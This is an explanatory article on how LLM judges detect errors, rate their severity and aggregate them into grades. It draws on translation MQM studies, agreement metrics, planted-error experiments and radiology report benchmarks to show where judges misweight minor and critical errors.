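# Why LLM judges overweight minor details and underweight critical errors

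## How does a language model grade text, and where does severity enter?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades text, usually text that another model wrote. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and the grades help them decide which model is better and which is ready for release. To grade well, a judge must find the errors in a text and weigh each one by its severity. A judge might find every error in a medicine leaflet and still give it the wrong grade, because it deducts as many points for a clumsy phrase as for a wrong dose.

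According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting judging abilities from LLMs, a judge's prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more answers to it, the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may return a grade alone or add an explanation.

LLM judges commonly perform three grading tasks. The judge may score a single text, say from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. It may choose the better of two texts, with or without the option of a tie. Or it may pass or fail a text, as when it marks a quiz answer correct or incorrect. The tasks overlap, since two separate scores imply a choice, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts scores into preferences this way. But the severity of an error affects each result differently. In a score, it determines how many points the judge deducts. In a choice, it matters only relative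 to the faults of the other text, and in a pass/fail verdict, it matters only if it changes the verdict.

Developers often give the judge a reference or a rubric to grade against. A reference is a model answer or an expert's text. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes it as a target for checking correctness and coverage that also discourages a judge from preferring long or irrelevant answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored single texts from 1 to 5, and the preferences implied by those scores matched human choices 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one. A rubric is a list of criteria, with or without a stated weight for each. Neither aid settles how much a given departure should lower the grade, and a reference makes harmless differences in wording easier to see along with fatal mistakes.

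### Detection, severity and aggregation

We can divide grading into three steps. Detection is finding an error. Severity assessment is judging how much the error matters to the purpose of the text. Aggregation is applying a rule to combine the findings into one score or verdict.

Professional graders of translations mark the faulty words, label each error with a severity and then add up penalties, as *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) explains. Some LLM judges follow the same procedure. Others give only a score, which hides how they judged severity and combined the errors. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of translated comics, had judges list errors with severity labels and also score each page out of 100. The prompt told them to start from 100 and deduct more for a major error than for a minor one, but it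 didn't specify how many points. A single score therefore doesn't show how much a judge deducted for a major error, and estimating that amount takes a large set of scored texts.

A grade can go wrong at any of the steps, but a failure of detection is the hardest to recover from, because a judge cannot weigh an error it has not found. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in 225 machine-translated test items in nine languages. GPT-5.2, the best of four language models on the same items, found 44% of the marked errors. A small wording error in this kind of material can ruin a test item. In one Danish item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet became metres, which invalidated the calculation. A judge that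 misses the change to metres makes a serious mistake in detection rather than in judging severity.

To separate missed errors from mislabeled ones, a study has to count a serious error as found whatever label the judge gives it. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) did this for English–Russian translation. GPT-5.4, using a well-known prompt called GEMBA-MQM, found 45.0% of the errors that experts had rated severe. The paper's best set-up, which merges the findings of three models, found 82.0%. So missed errors depend partly on how developers set up the judge.

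An LLM judge can notice an error but misjudge its severity. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge graded the fields of citations that other models had written, and a human annotator regraded 521 of those fields. They agreed on 80.4%. In 44 of the 102 disagreements, the judge called a field false and the human called it partly right. The reverse happened once. Much of the disagreement came from the field for publication type. The judge marked any mismatch there as false, while the human followed the guideline and gave partial credit for a related type, so both noticed the mismatch but disagreed about its severity. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) also found that people and models rate the same planted errors differently.

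### Misweighting and harshness

A judge overweights an error when the error lowers the score more than a stated human standard calls for, and underweights it when the error lowers the score less. The standard has to be stated because how serious an error is depends on what the text is for. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a client for legal translation who might tolerate five penalty points per thousand words, while a client for technical help written by users might accept 28.

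Misweighting errors is different from being uniformly harsh or lenient. Suppose the standard deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. A judge that in effect deducts 2 and 10 is harsh, but it ranks texts exactly as the standard does. A judge that deducts 2 and 5 overweights minor errors and will sometimes prefer the wrong text. When a judge chooses between two texts, only the ratio of the deductions matters, so overweighting minor errors has the same effect as underweighting major ones. Only scores or a fixed pass mark can distinguish the two.

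How large can plain harshness be? Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219. Yet the correlation between judge and human marks stayed between .47 and .56 for all twelve. (Sunkavalli calls this harshness "severity", the usual term in educational testing. There it is a property of the grader. Here severity always belongs to the error.)

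A uniform offset is easy to correct. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it. This cut the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, so most of the disagreement remained. Some of it may be misweighting and some is surely noise in the human marks, but whole-essay scores are not enough to separate the two. Harshness is also not always uniform. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on the weak ones.

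Human experts, whose labels are the standard for evaluating judges, often disagree with one another. When Popov and colleagues compared expert linguists, an expert found only 46.8% of the errors a colleague had marked, and 65.3% of the severe ones. A judge that disagrees with one expert's labels may therefore agree with another's.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Translation is the field with the most explicit standard. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) grew out of a European research project in the early 2010s, and both human graders and LLM judges now use it. The grader marks the span of words that contains an error, names the type of error (a mistranslation, say, or bad grammar) and assigns a severity. Lommel and colleagues, several of whom sit on the council that maintains MQM, define the levels by their effect on the reader's use of the text:

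- A neutral remark records a preference and costs nothing.
- A minor error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- A major error seriously affects these things, for instance through a significant change of meaning.
- A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

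The score follows by arithmetic. The grader multiplies the number of errors at each level by the penalty for that level, adds up the results and divides by the number of words. In its simplest form:

score = 100 − 100 × (total penalty ÷ number of words)

An organisation can also weight the types of error, so that a mistranslation in a contract costs more than a lapse of style.

The most common penalties in research, 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, go back to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), in which Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators annotate the output of leading translation systems. The researchers fixed the minor penalty at 1, tried major penalties from 1 to 10, and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of the systems with the power to tell them apart. This is a sensible statistical reason, but the ratio doesn't come from measuring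 how much harm each kind of error does.

Other schemes use different multipliers. The older MQM guidelines recommended 1, 10 and 100. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, in *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), uses 50, 150 and 1,500 to grade its contractors' work.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Minor errors that cost as much as one major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
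| Older MQM guidelines | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | no such level | 5 |
| Lommel and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 3 |

Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because its meaning depends on context and they expected graders to judge it subjectively. They kept a penalty of 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse, and they cut the penalty for minor punctuation errors to 0.1. More recent work often restores the critical level. *LQM* (2026), for example, uses penalties of 1, 5 and 25.

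### Six small errors against one large one

Take two translations of a medicine leaflet, each 500 words long. Text A has six awkward phrases, all minor errors. Text B reads smoothly, but the warning not to take the medicine with alcohol has lost its "not". (Freitag and colleagues let graders mark at most five errors in one segment, usually a sentence or so, which is why the example needs a longer text.)

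With penalties of 1 and 5, text A loses 6 points and text B loses 5. Their scores are 98.8 and 99.0, so text B, the dangerous leaflet, scores higher. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, a client accepts ten penalty points per thousand words, which corresponds to a score of 99. With that pass mark, text B passes and text A fails.

The grader found every error and labeled each one correctly, since "major" is the highest label in a two-level scheme. The fault is entirely in how the scheme aggregates the errors into a score. If the scheme had a critical level with a penalty of 25, text B's score would drop to 95.0, well below text A's.

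If the judge mislabels one of the awkward phrases as major, Text A loses 10 points, five for that phrase and one for each of the others.

| What happens | Text A loses | Text B loses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost "not" costs 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Lost "not" costs 25 | 6 | 25 | A |
| Lost "not" costs 5, one minor error labelled major | 10 | 5 | B |
| Lost "not" costs 25, one minor error labelled major | 10 | 25 | A |
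| Lost "not" costs 25, one minor error labelled critical | 30 | 25 | B |
| Judge misses the lost "not" | 6 | 0 | B |

With the steeper penalties, the right text still wins after four such mistakes, but a fifth would change the result. Mislabelling a single phrase as critical would also make text B win again. Steep penalties protect against confusion between minor and major errors, but they make mistakes about what is critical far more damaging. A gate, a rule under which one failed criterion caps or fails the whole text, has the same effect. Lommel and colleagues note that in many systems a single critical error means automatic failure. Such a rule would reject text B regardless of its other merits, provided the judge notices the missing word and labels the error as critical.

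Real judges do differ from people in both the number of errors they mark and the labels they assign. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to mark MQM errors in Chinese–English translations. It marked 3.29 errors per segment, while human annotators marked 1.59. It labelled 0.66 errors major for each minor one, compared with 0.27 for the humans. With penalties of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, GPT-4o deducted about 8.5 points per segment and the humans about 2.9. The extra errors roughly double the penalty, and the larger share of major labels raises it by a further factor of 1.4. Because the two sets of errors differ, this does not prove that GPT-4o inflated the severity of errors the humans had also seen. Wang and colleagues inspected samples and judged many of the extra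 errors to be real but subtle.

### Why good agreement can hide the fault

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its grades with human ones and reporting a single figure, such as the share of verdicts that match. That figure can be high even when the judge passes the texts with the most serious errors.

Suppose experts grade 100 texts, failing eight for a critical error and passing the other 92. Three judges then grade the same texts. The first passes everything. The second rarely fails a sound text but misses most of the critical errors. The third catches nearly all the critical errors but wrongly fails some sound texts.

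| Judge | Bad texts failed (of 8) | Sound texts passed (of 92) | Agreement with experts | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 92 | 92% | 50% | 0 |
| Lets most critical errors go | 2 | 92 | 94% | 63% | .38 |
| Catches most critical errors | 7 | 84 | 91% | 89% | .56 |

Simple agreement ranks the judge that catches most critical errors last, behind one that need not read the texts at all, because the eight bad texts are too few to affect the total much. Balanced accuracy ranks the judges sensibly because it averages the success rate on bad texts with the success rate on sound ones, so each group counts for half. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, also ranks them sensibly here.

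The numbers in the table are invented, but published studies report the same pattern. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy caught 76%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high raw agreement between judges but chance-corrected agreement near zero, especially where one verdict dominated. Collot and colleagues point out that kappa also depends on how rare the bad cases are, and can fall towards zero even for a judge that handles them well.

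A judge can also agree with humans on most answers and still get the overall score badly wrong. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave thirteen judges reference answers to quiz questions and asked them to mark a model's answers correct or incorrect. Some judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of the answers still gave the model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

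Correlation can also stay high when a judge misses critical errors. Suppose a judge orders the 92 sound texts out of the 100 exactly as the experts do but ignores critical errors, so that the eight bad texts are scattered evenly through its ranking instead of placed at the bottom. Its rank correlation with the experts is still about .85. A judge can also get a high correlation by reaching the right total through the wrong errors. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that their correlations depend on the number and severity labels of the errors in each segment, whether or not the judge marked the right words.

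The effect of misjudging severity depends on how common major errors are in the material. Major errors made up 12.1% of the errors that Freitag and colleagues' translators marked in English–German, and 46.7% in Chinese–English. A judge that gives major errors the wrong weight will struggle to correlate well with the experts when nearly half the errors are major, but if major errors are scarce, only a separate count of them will reveal the problem.

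## Once a judge has found an error, does it rate its seriousness as people do?

LLM judges often rate an error's seriousness differently than people do. Some call ordinary slips major, and others rate serious errors as minor. The best judges in the studies below differ from an expert about as much as a second expert does.

Researchers can study severity apart from detection by planting a single known error in a correct text and comparing the judge's scores for different kinds of error.

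### One planted error at a time

*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* reports an experiment of this kind from June 2025. Two native speakers of Mandarin wrote a correct description for each of nine photographs, then made four faulty versions of each description by changing one Chinese character. One photograph shows a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis. In the faulty versions, the man became a woman (gender) or a boy (age), or his shirt became a coat (clothing type) or purple (clothing colour). One photograph was used for practice. The other eight, each with four errors shown in two ways, made 64 items.

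Twenty-five university students rated the quality of each description on a slider from 0 to 100. They saw the faulty description beside the photograph in half the items and beside the correct description in the other half. Four models then rated the same items three times each: GPT-4o, ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The two DeepSeek models cannot read images, so they rated only the text version.

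The paper's statistical estimates give these average scores when the photograph was in view:

| Planted error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People and GPT-4o both rated gender errors as the worst, but they differed on colour and age. People scored colour errors about 20 points below age errors, while GPT-4o scored them about 2 points above, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

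GPT-4o may have overlooked some of the colour errors. Both judges and people give high scores when they miss an error, and the students weren't told that the descriptions contained any. The students also responded fastest to gender and colour errors, the two kinds they scored lowest, so some of what looks like severity may reflect how easy an error is to notice.

In the text version, the correct wording appears beside the faulty wording and only one character differs. People still scored colour errors 12 points below age errors, while GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models scored them 1 to 4 points above. Trouble reading photographs therefore can't fully explain the difference between these models and people.

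Comparing the two versions also distinguishes misweighting from leniency. When the correct description replaced the photograph, GPT-4o's scores rose by about 32 points for age errors and by nearly as much for the other three kinds. It became far more lenient but kept almost the same gaps between its scores for different errors. People's scores for age and gender errors barely changed, while those for colour and clothing type rose by about 6 points.

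Doubao came closest to ranking the kinds of error as people did, but its ratings covered a narrower range. When the photograph was shown, it rated the worst and mildest kinds of error 14 points apart, while people rated them 28 points apart. Most of its differences between kinds of error were too small to be statistically reliable. A judge like this ranks errors sensibly one at a time but still gives the worse ones too little extra weight when a text contains several.

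DeepSeek-V3 also agreed well with people overall but weighted some errors differently. It had the highest correlation with people on the text version, .78, but failed to separate colour errors from age errors in seriousness. The researchers recommended it as the best evaluator of the four, with a warning about texts that contain many colour errors.

The experiment used only eight photographs and 25 students, and all four models are now old. Every description contained an error, so there is no score for a correct description. Without one, we can't tell how many points each error took off, only how the scores for different errors compare.

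The human ranking is also unstable. The experiment adapted one that Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues ran in 2020. Participants in the earlier experiment rated colour errors worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age, while the students put gender first, then colour, age and clothing type. The earlier participants worked online and saw the correct description along with the image, which may explain some of the difference. Both groups still rated colour errors as worse than age errors, the contrast GPT-4o missed.

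A more serious problem is that nobody told the students what the descriptions were for. A wrong colour matters much more in a clothing catalogue than in a caption about a tennis match. The students' scores therefore reflect a general sense of what makes a description bad, which is a weaker standard than one based on the consequences of an error. The translation studies come closer to that standard, because their severity labels refer to what a reader would misunderstand.

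### How freely do judges call an error major?

In Wang and colleagues' zero-shot experiment, where the prompt contained no worked examples, three models marked errors in Chinese–English translations and labelled each one major or minor. GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 used the label "major" even more freely than GPT-4o, whose results are in the first section.

| Judge | Major errors per segment (judge / human) | Minor errors per segment (judge / human) | Major errors per minor one (judge / human) |
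|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.99 / 0.27 | 0.80 / 1.12 | 1.24 / 0.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.29 / 0.34 | 1.29 / 1.23 | 1.0 / 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 1.31 / 0.34 | 1.97 / 1.25 | 0.66 / 0.27 |

(The human figures vary between rows because each row covers only the segments for which that model returned readable output. For GPT-4 Turbo that was about 70% of them.)

In the most striking case, GPT-4 Turbo marked nearly four times as many major errors as the human annotators but fewer minor ones, so its strictness did not come from marking more minor errors. Per segment, it marked 0.4 more errors in total but 0.7 more major ones. This suggests that it rated as major some errors that the humans rated as minor, but the totals can't prove it because, as with GPT-4o, the judge and the humans marked different errors.

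The prompt probably explains part of this. The models had to label errors "major" or "minor" under the MQM scheme, but the prompt didn't define "major", so each model had to use its own definition. With a fuller prompt and a five-point scale, GPT-4o labeled a smaller share of the errors it found as major than the annotators did.

Some of the strictness was also defensible. In one sample that Wang and colleagues inspected, a Chinese sentence meaning "The battery is in use" was translated as "The battery is working", and GPT-4o marked "working" as a major accuracy error. The meanings do differ, since a battery can work without being in use, but whether the error is major depends on what the reader wants to know about the battery.

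In another sample, GPT-4 Turbo marked a minor error in "Anti-fraud tips" because "Fraud prevention tips" might be better. Wang and colleagues accept this one too, but the case is weaker because many editors would call it a preference, and MQM deducts no points for a preference. In a third case, GPT-4 Turbo marked a future tense as wrong, which is harder to defend because Chinese doesn't mark tense and the source sentence left the time unclear.

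### Newer judges beside a human expert

A better test would look only at errors that an expert considers serious and that the judge has found, and check how the judge rated them. The English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues allows this test. Three professional linguists independently annotated the same 600 translated segments and rated every error from 1 to 5, where 1 is trivial, 2 and 3 are minor, 4 is major and 5 is critical. The researchers used two of the three sets of annotations as the standard and scored the third linguist against it in the same way as the models, so each model can be compared with a human.

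Recall for serious errors, meaning those the standard rated 4 or 5, is measured in two ways. The first, used in the previous section, counts every serious error the judge marked, whatever rating the judge gave it. The second counts only those the judge rated 3 or higher, so it leaves out serious errors that the judge marked but rated 1 or 2.

The third expert's recall falls from 65.3% by the first measure to 54.0% by the second. The difference is 11.3 points, and 11.3 ÷ 65.3 is about 17%. So the expert gave roughly one in six of the serious errors they found a rating of 2 or lower. The same calculation works for the models:

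| Judge | Serious errors found | Found and rated 3 or higher | Share of found errors rated 2 or lower | Errors per segment the judge rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 17% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 53.1% | 27% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 45.4% | 30% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 18% | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 21% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 16% | 1.09 |
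| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 12% | 6.12 |

GPT-5.4 found more of the serious errors than the expert did, and it underrated almost the same share of those it found. GPT-5.2 underrated 30%. Each set of expert annotations contains about 670 serious errors, so a 12-point gap is probably real but a one-point gap is not meaningful.

The shares are approximate for two reasons. A judge's mark counts as a match if it overlaps the expert's by even one character, so the judge may sometimes have marked a different, less serious error in the same words. Also, a rating of 3 passes the second test, although 3 is still minor on this scale. If the test required a major rating, every judge in the table, including the human, would show more underrating.

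The last column matters as much as the one before it, because any judge can avoid underrating serious errors by calling more errors serious. DeepSeek-V3.2 underrated only 12% of the serious errors it found, a smaller share than the expert did, but it rated 6.12 errors per segment as major or critical, against the expert's 1.01. Only 15% of its high ratings matched an error that was also rated serious in the standard, compared with 65% of the expert's. GPT-5.4 gave more high ratings than the expert, but 64% of them matched.

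Another result from the same paper suggests that a judge can label fewer errors as serious than experts do and still score more harshly overall. On 600 further segments, Popov and colleagues merged the findings of three models into one report. It listed 8.09 errors per segment, against the experts' 5.60, but rated only 0.78 per segment as major or critical, against the experts' 1.00. Its average accuracy score was still far lower, at 60.2 against the experts' 76.6. We would see this pattern if the many small errors weighed too heavily in the total, but also if the scoring were uniformly harsh, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

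### Have judges got better at this?

Together, the two translation studies seem to show that judges are rapidly getting closer to human ratings of seriousness. Wang and colleagues' judges marked between 0.66 and 1.24 major errors for each minor one, while humans marked about a quarter as many major errors as minor ones. In the English–Russian data, the ratio of errors rated 4 or 5 to those rated 2 or 3 is again about a quarter for the human expert (0.24). It is 0.27 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for GPT-5.4, both much nearer to the expert than GPT-4 Turbo was.

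But the later study differed in much more than its models. It used another language pair, longer passages, a five-point scale and different annotators. Its prompt explained the severity scale and included two worked examples, chosen to cover a range of error types and severities. Any of these differences could bring a judge's labels closer to an expert's.

Results within the later study also suggest that newer models aren't the whole explanation. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were all given the same prompt and the same two examples. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three, marked 0.20 major errors per minor one, slightly fewer than the expert, so a good prompt may explain much of the restraint. The share of underrated errors also didn't fall steadily with newer models. It was 27% for GPT-4.1, 30% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for GPT-5.4.

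The comparison shows only that a strong tendency to call errors major isn't built into every LLM judge and hasn't disappeared. Several models avoid it under at least one prompt, but DeepSeek-V3.2, given that same prompt, still marked six times as many serious errors as the expert. Measuring progress properly would require running the older and newer models with the same prompt on the same translations.

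### Two panels that err differently

Two studies of translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture, show how much the choice of judge matters. In both, three models vote on whether a whole passage is valid, contains a minor error or contains a major error, and a human trained in Pali labels the same passages. Both studies define a major error by its effect on the reader.

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) defines a major error as one that would materially mislead a reader who had only the translation. In one verse, the daughters of the demon Māra promise to tie up a man and bring him under their father's power. A model's translation has them tie up their father instead. The human and all three judges called this error major. Other faults can be minor or major depending on their effect. For example, Pali texts often abbreviate repeated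 formulas, and a translation that leaves such a gap unfilled has a minor error if the reader can still follow the passage and a major one if the meaning is lost.

That panel, made up of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, labelled 300 passages. The second study, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 passages.

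| Human label | First panel: valid / minor / major | Second panel: valid / minor / major |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 213 / 14 / 0 | 208 / 96 / 6 |
| Minor error | 36 / 17 / 5 | 4 / 69 / 26 |
| Major error | 0 / 5 / 10 | 1 / 5 / 85 |

The first panel's main weakness was that it missed minor errors, or at least didn't label them as errors. It rated 36 of the 58 passages with minor errors as valid. It rated none of the 15 major errors as valid, but it rated 5 of them as minor. It also rated 5 minor errors as major, so it both understated and overstated severity.

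The second panel missed very few errors, and when it misjudged their severity, it usually rated them too high. In the 95 passages where it recognised what the human called a minor error, it rated the error as major 26 times. In the 90 where it recognised a major error, it rated the error as minor only 5 times.

Neither set of figures gives an error rate for ordinary use. Metzger chose the 500 passages to be difficult, and picked 80 of them partly because the panel had already called them major, which gives the human more major labels to overturn. The first study has only 15 major errors, so a few different decisions would change the result. Its judges and human labeller were also told to choose "minor" when in doubt. Still, the two panels did similar work under similar definitions of severity, and only one clearly tended to overrate errors. A developer who has measured one judge's bias can't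 assume that a replacement will have the same one.

Each of these studies relied on a single human labeller, who was also one of its authors. We therefore don't know how often a second Pali scholar would have changed a passage's rating from minor to major, or from major to minor.

### How firm is the human standard?

Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge's disagreement with an expert is a fault only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. GPT-5.4's underrating of serious errors is therefore unremarkable, since the human expert did nearly the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, marked six serious errors per segment, far more than any of the experts did.

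Experts agree much more on how common serious errors are than on which errors are serious. In Popov and colleagues' data, the two sets of annotations that formed the standard have almost the same number of major and critical errors per segment, 1.13 and 1.11. Yet roughly one in three errors that the third expert rated as serious matched no serious error in the standard. In some of these cases, a colleague must have seen the error and thought it minor; in others, the colleague didn't mark it.

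*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a paper from Apple, provides the broadest evidence on human agreement. It compares four models with human annotators on three collections of translations, one of which covers 70 language pairs. It measures how often two annotators marked overlapping words and gave them the same severity, using an F1 score that runs from 0 (no shared marks) to 1 (complete agreement).

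| Collection | Severity | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a human | Three other models and a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test set, 2023 | Minor | .33 | .17 | .12 to .16 |
| | Major | .45 | .43 | .31 to .43 |
| Web pages, 70 language pairs | Minor | .27 | .19 | .15 to .18 |
| | Major | .20 | .24 | .10 to .17 |
| Public test set, 2025 | Minor | .23 | .15 | .12 to .16 |
| | Major | .32 | .22 | .21 to .22 |

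Agreement between humans scored below one half in every case. On the first two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with humans about major errors roughly as well as humans agreed with one another, but clearly less well about minor errors. On the 2025 set, it agreed less well about both. These scores reflect detection as well as severity, because an error that only one side marked counts as a disagreement. Still, they suggest that a judge's worst disagreements with people are often about minor errors.

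On the web pages, humans agreed less about major errors than about minor ones, which is surprising if major errors are more obvious. Poor annotation, and not just differences in taste, may be part of the reason. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the overall scores from two rounds of human annotation agreed about as well as chance or worse, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues think this suggests that one of the rounds was faulty.

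The lowest figures for human agreement come from Wang and colleagues, who compared annotators' total scores on the same Chinese–English segments from 2022. Among the six pairs of annotators who shared at least 280 segments, correlations ranged from about zero to .29, and four were below .06. A judge's correlation with human scores is limited to the square root of the correlation between two annotators, so if annotators correlated at .04 everywhere, no judge could exceed about .2. GPT-4o reached .49 against human scores from the same series of annotation campaigns, so the very low figures can't describe all of the data. They are still a reason to distrust any comparison that relies on one annotator.

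Experts can also change their judgement after seeing the errors models mark. Popov and colleagues showed one group of experts the merged report from three models and let them revise their annotations. The average rose from 5.60 to 7.04 errors per segment, but serious errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11, so more than 90% of the increase was in errors below the major level. This fits Wang and colleagues' impression that many of the extra errors models mark are real but subtle. However, the experiment recorded what the experts changed but not whether the changes were right, so they may also have been deferring to the report.

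People agree very closely when a rule fixes the severity in advance. In the 2025 collection, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share. The instructions required annotators to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. The human annotators followed this rule, and their agreement was above .90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The four models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, and their agreement with the humans fell below zero. It is unclear from the scores whether the models failed to recognise the variety or recognised it and didn't apply the rule.

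## Do judges treat harmless differences as disqualifying?

Many do, especially when they grade a text by comparing it with a reference. The best evidence comes from radiology, where eight LLM judges read reports that differed from a radiologist's only in harmless ways. Seven of the judges each accepted fewer than two-thirds of those reports, and the eighth accepted about five in six.

A radiology report describes what a scan or X-ray shows. Other doctors use it to choose a treatment, so the severity of an error depends on its consequences. Reporting a tumour as 4 cm instead of 8 cm may lead to the wrong treatment, whereas writing "lesion" instead of "mass" does not affect treatment.

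### Dangerous changes and harmless ones

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, built a benchmark of 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Each pair consists of a real report and a version in which the model DeepSeek-R1 had changed one thing. In 200 pairs the change is clinically significant, meaning that it could affect a diagnosis or a treatment. In the other 200 it is harmless. Clinicians checked every pair. The changes cover twelve aspects of a report, including these three:

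| Aspect | Clinically significant change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | A 3-cm mass becomes an 8-cm mass | A breathing tube within 1 cm of the fork in the windpipe is now within 0.9 cm |
| Location | Rib fractures move from the left side to the right | "Left retrocardiac opacity" becomes an opacity behind the heart on the left |
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumothorax" (air around the lung) becomes "Pneumothorax is present" | "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion" |

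The benchmark gives each judge two scores. Discrimination is the share of significant changes that lead the judge to reject the report. Robustness is the share of harmless changes after which the judge still accepts the report. A judge that rejects everything scores 100% on discrimination and 0% on robustness, so neither score means much alone.

Li and colleagues first used the pairs to compare the average scores that older automatic metrics gave to each half. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, averaged 78.5 out of 100 for reports with a significant error and 41.9 for those with harmless differences. GREEN, which uses an LLM to list errors, barely distinguished the two, with averages of 74.3 and 74.8.

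Li and colleagues kept most of the report around a significant change, but often cut the text around a harmless one so that a metric couldn't give a high score just because the two reports looked alike. This explains part of BLEU's poor result, since rewording a short fragment changes most of its words. It may also make a harmless change look more important to an LLM judge, because little other text remains. Different judges' scores can therefore be compared within either half of the test, but one judge's scores are not strictly comparable across the two halves.

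### Eight judges on the same pairs

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, gave the 400 pairs to eight LLMs. In their one-pass test, they used a single prompt to ask each judge to list the errors in the changed report and label each one critical, significant or insignificant. In the prompt, they defined a critical error as a contradiction within the report, a significant error as one that meaningfully alters or misleads a clinical decision, and an insignificant error as one that is a matter of style or does no harm. This gave the judges more guidance than those in Wang and colleagues' translation study, whose prompt did not define "major".

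A fixed rule then determined the verdict from the labels. The report was unacceptable if the judge labelled any error critical or significant, and acceptable if the judge listed only insignificant errors.

| Judge | Significant changes caught | Harmless changes tolerated | Average of the two | Harmless reports not accepted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 87.8% | 32 |
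| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 81.8% | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 75.8% | 85 |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 70.5% | 115 |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 61.5% | 154 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 52.3% | 184 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% | 182 |

GPT-5.1 missed only 3 of the 200 significant changes, but it failed to accept 115 of the 200 harmless ones. A judge that rejects every report would average 50%, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did little better. Medical training didn't reliably help, since Hulu-Med-32B accepted far fewer harmless changes than several general models. The sampling error on each tolerance score is at most 7 percentage points, much smaller than the gap between the best and worst judges.

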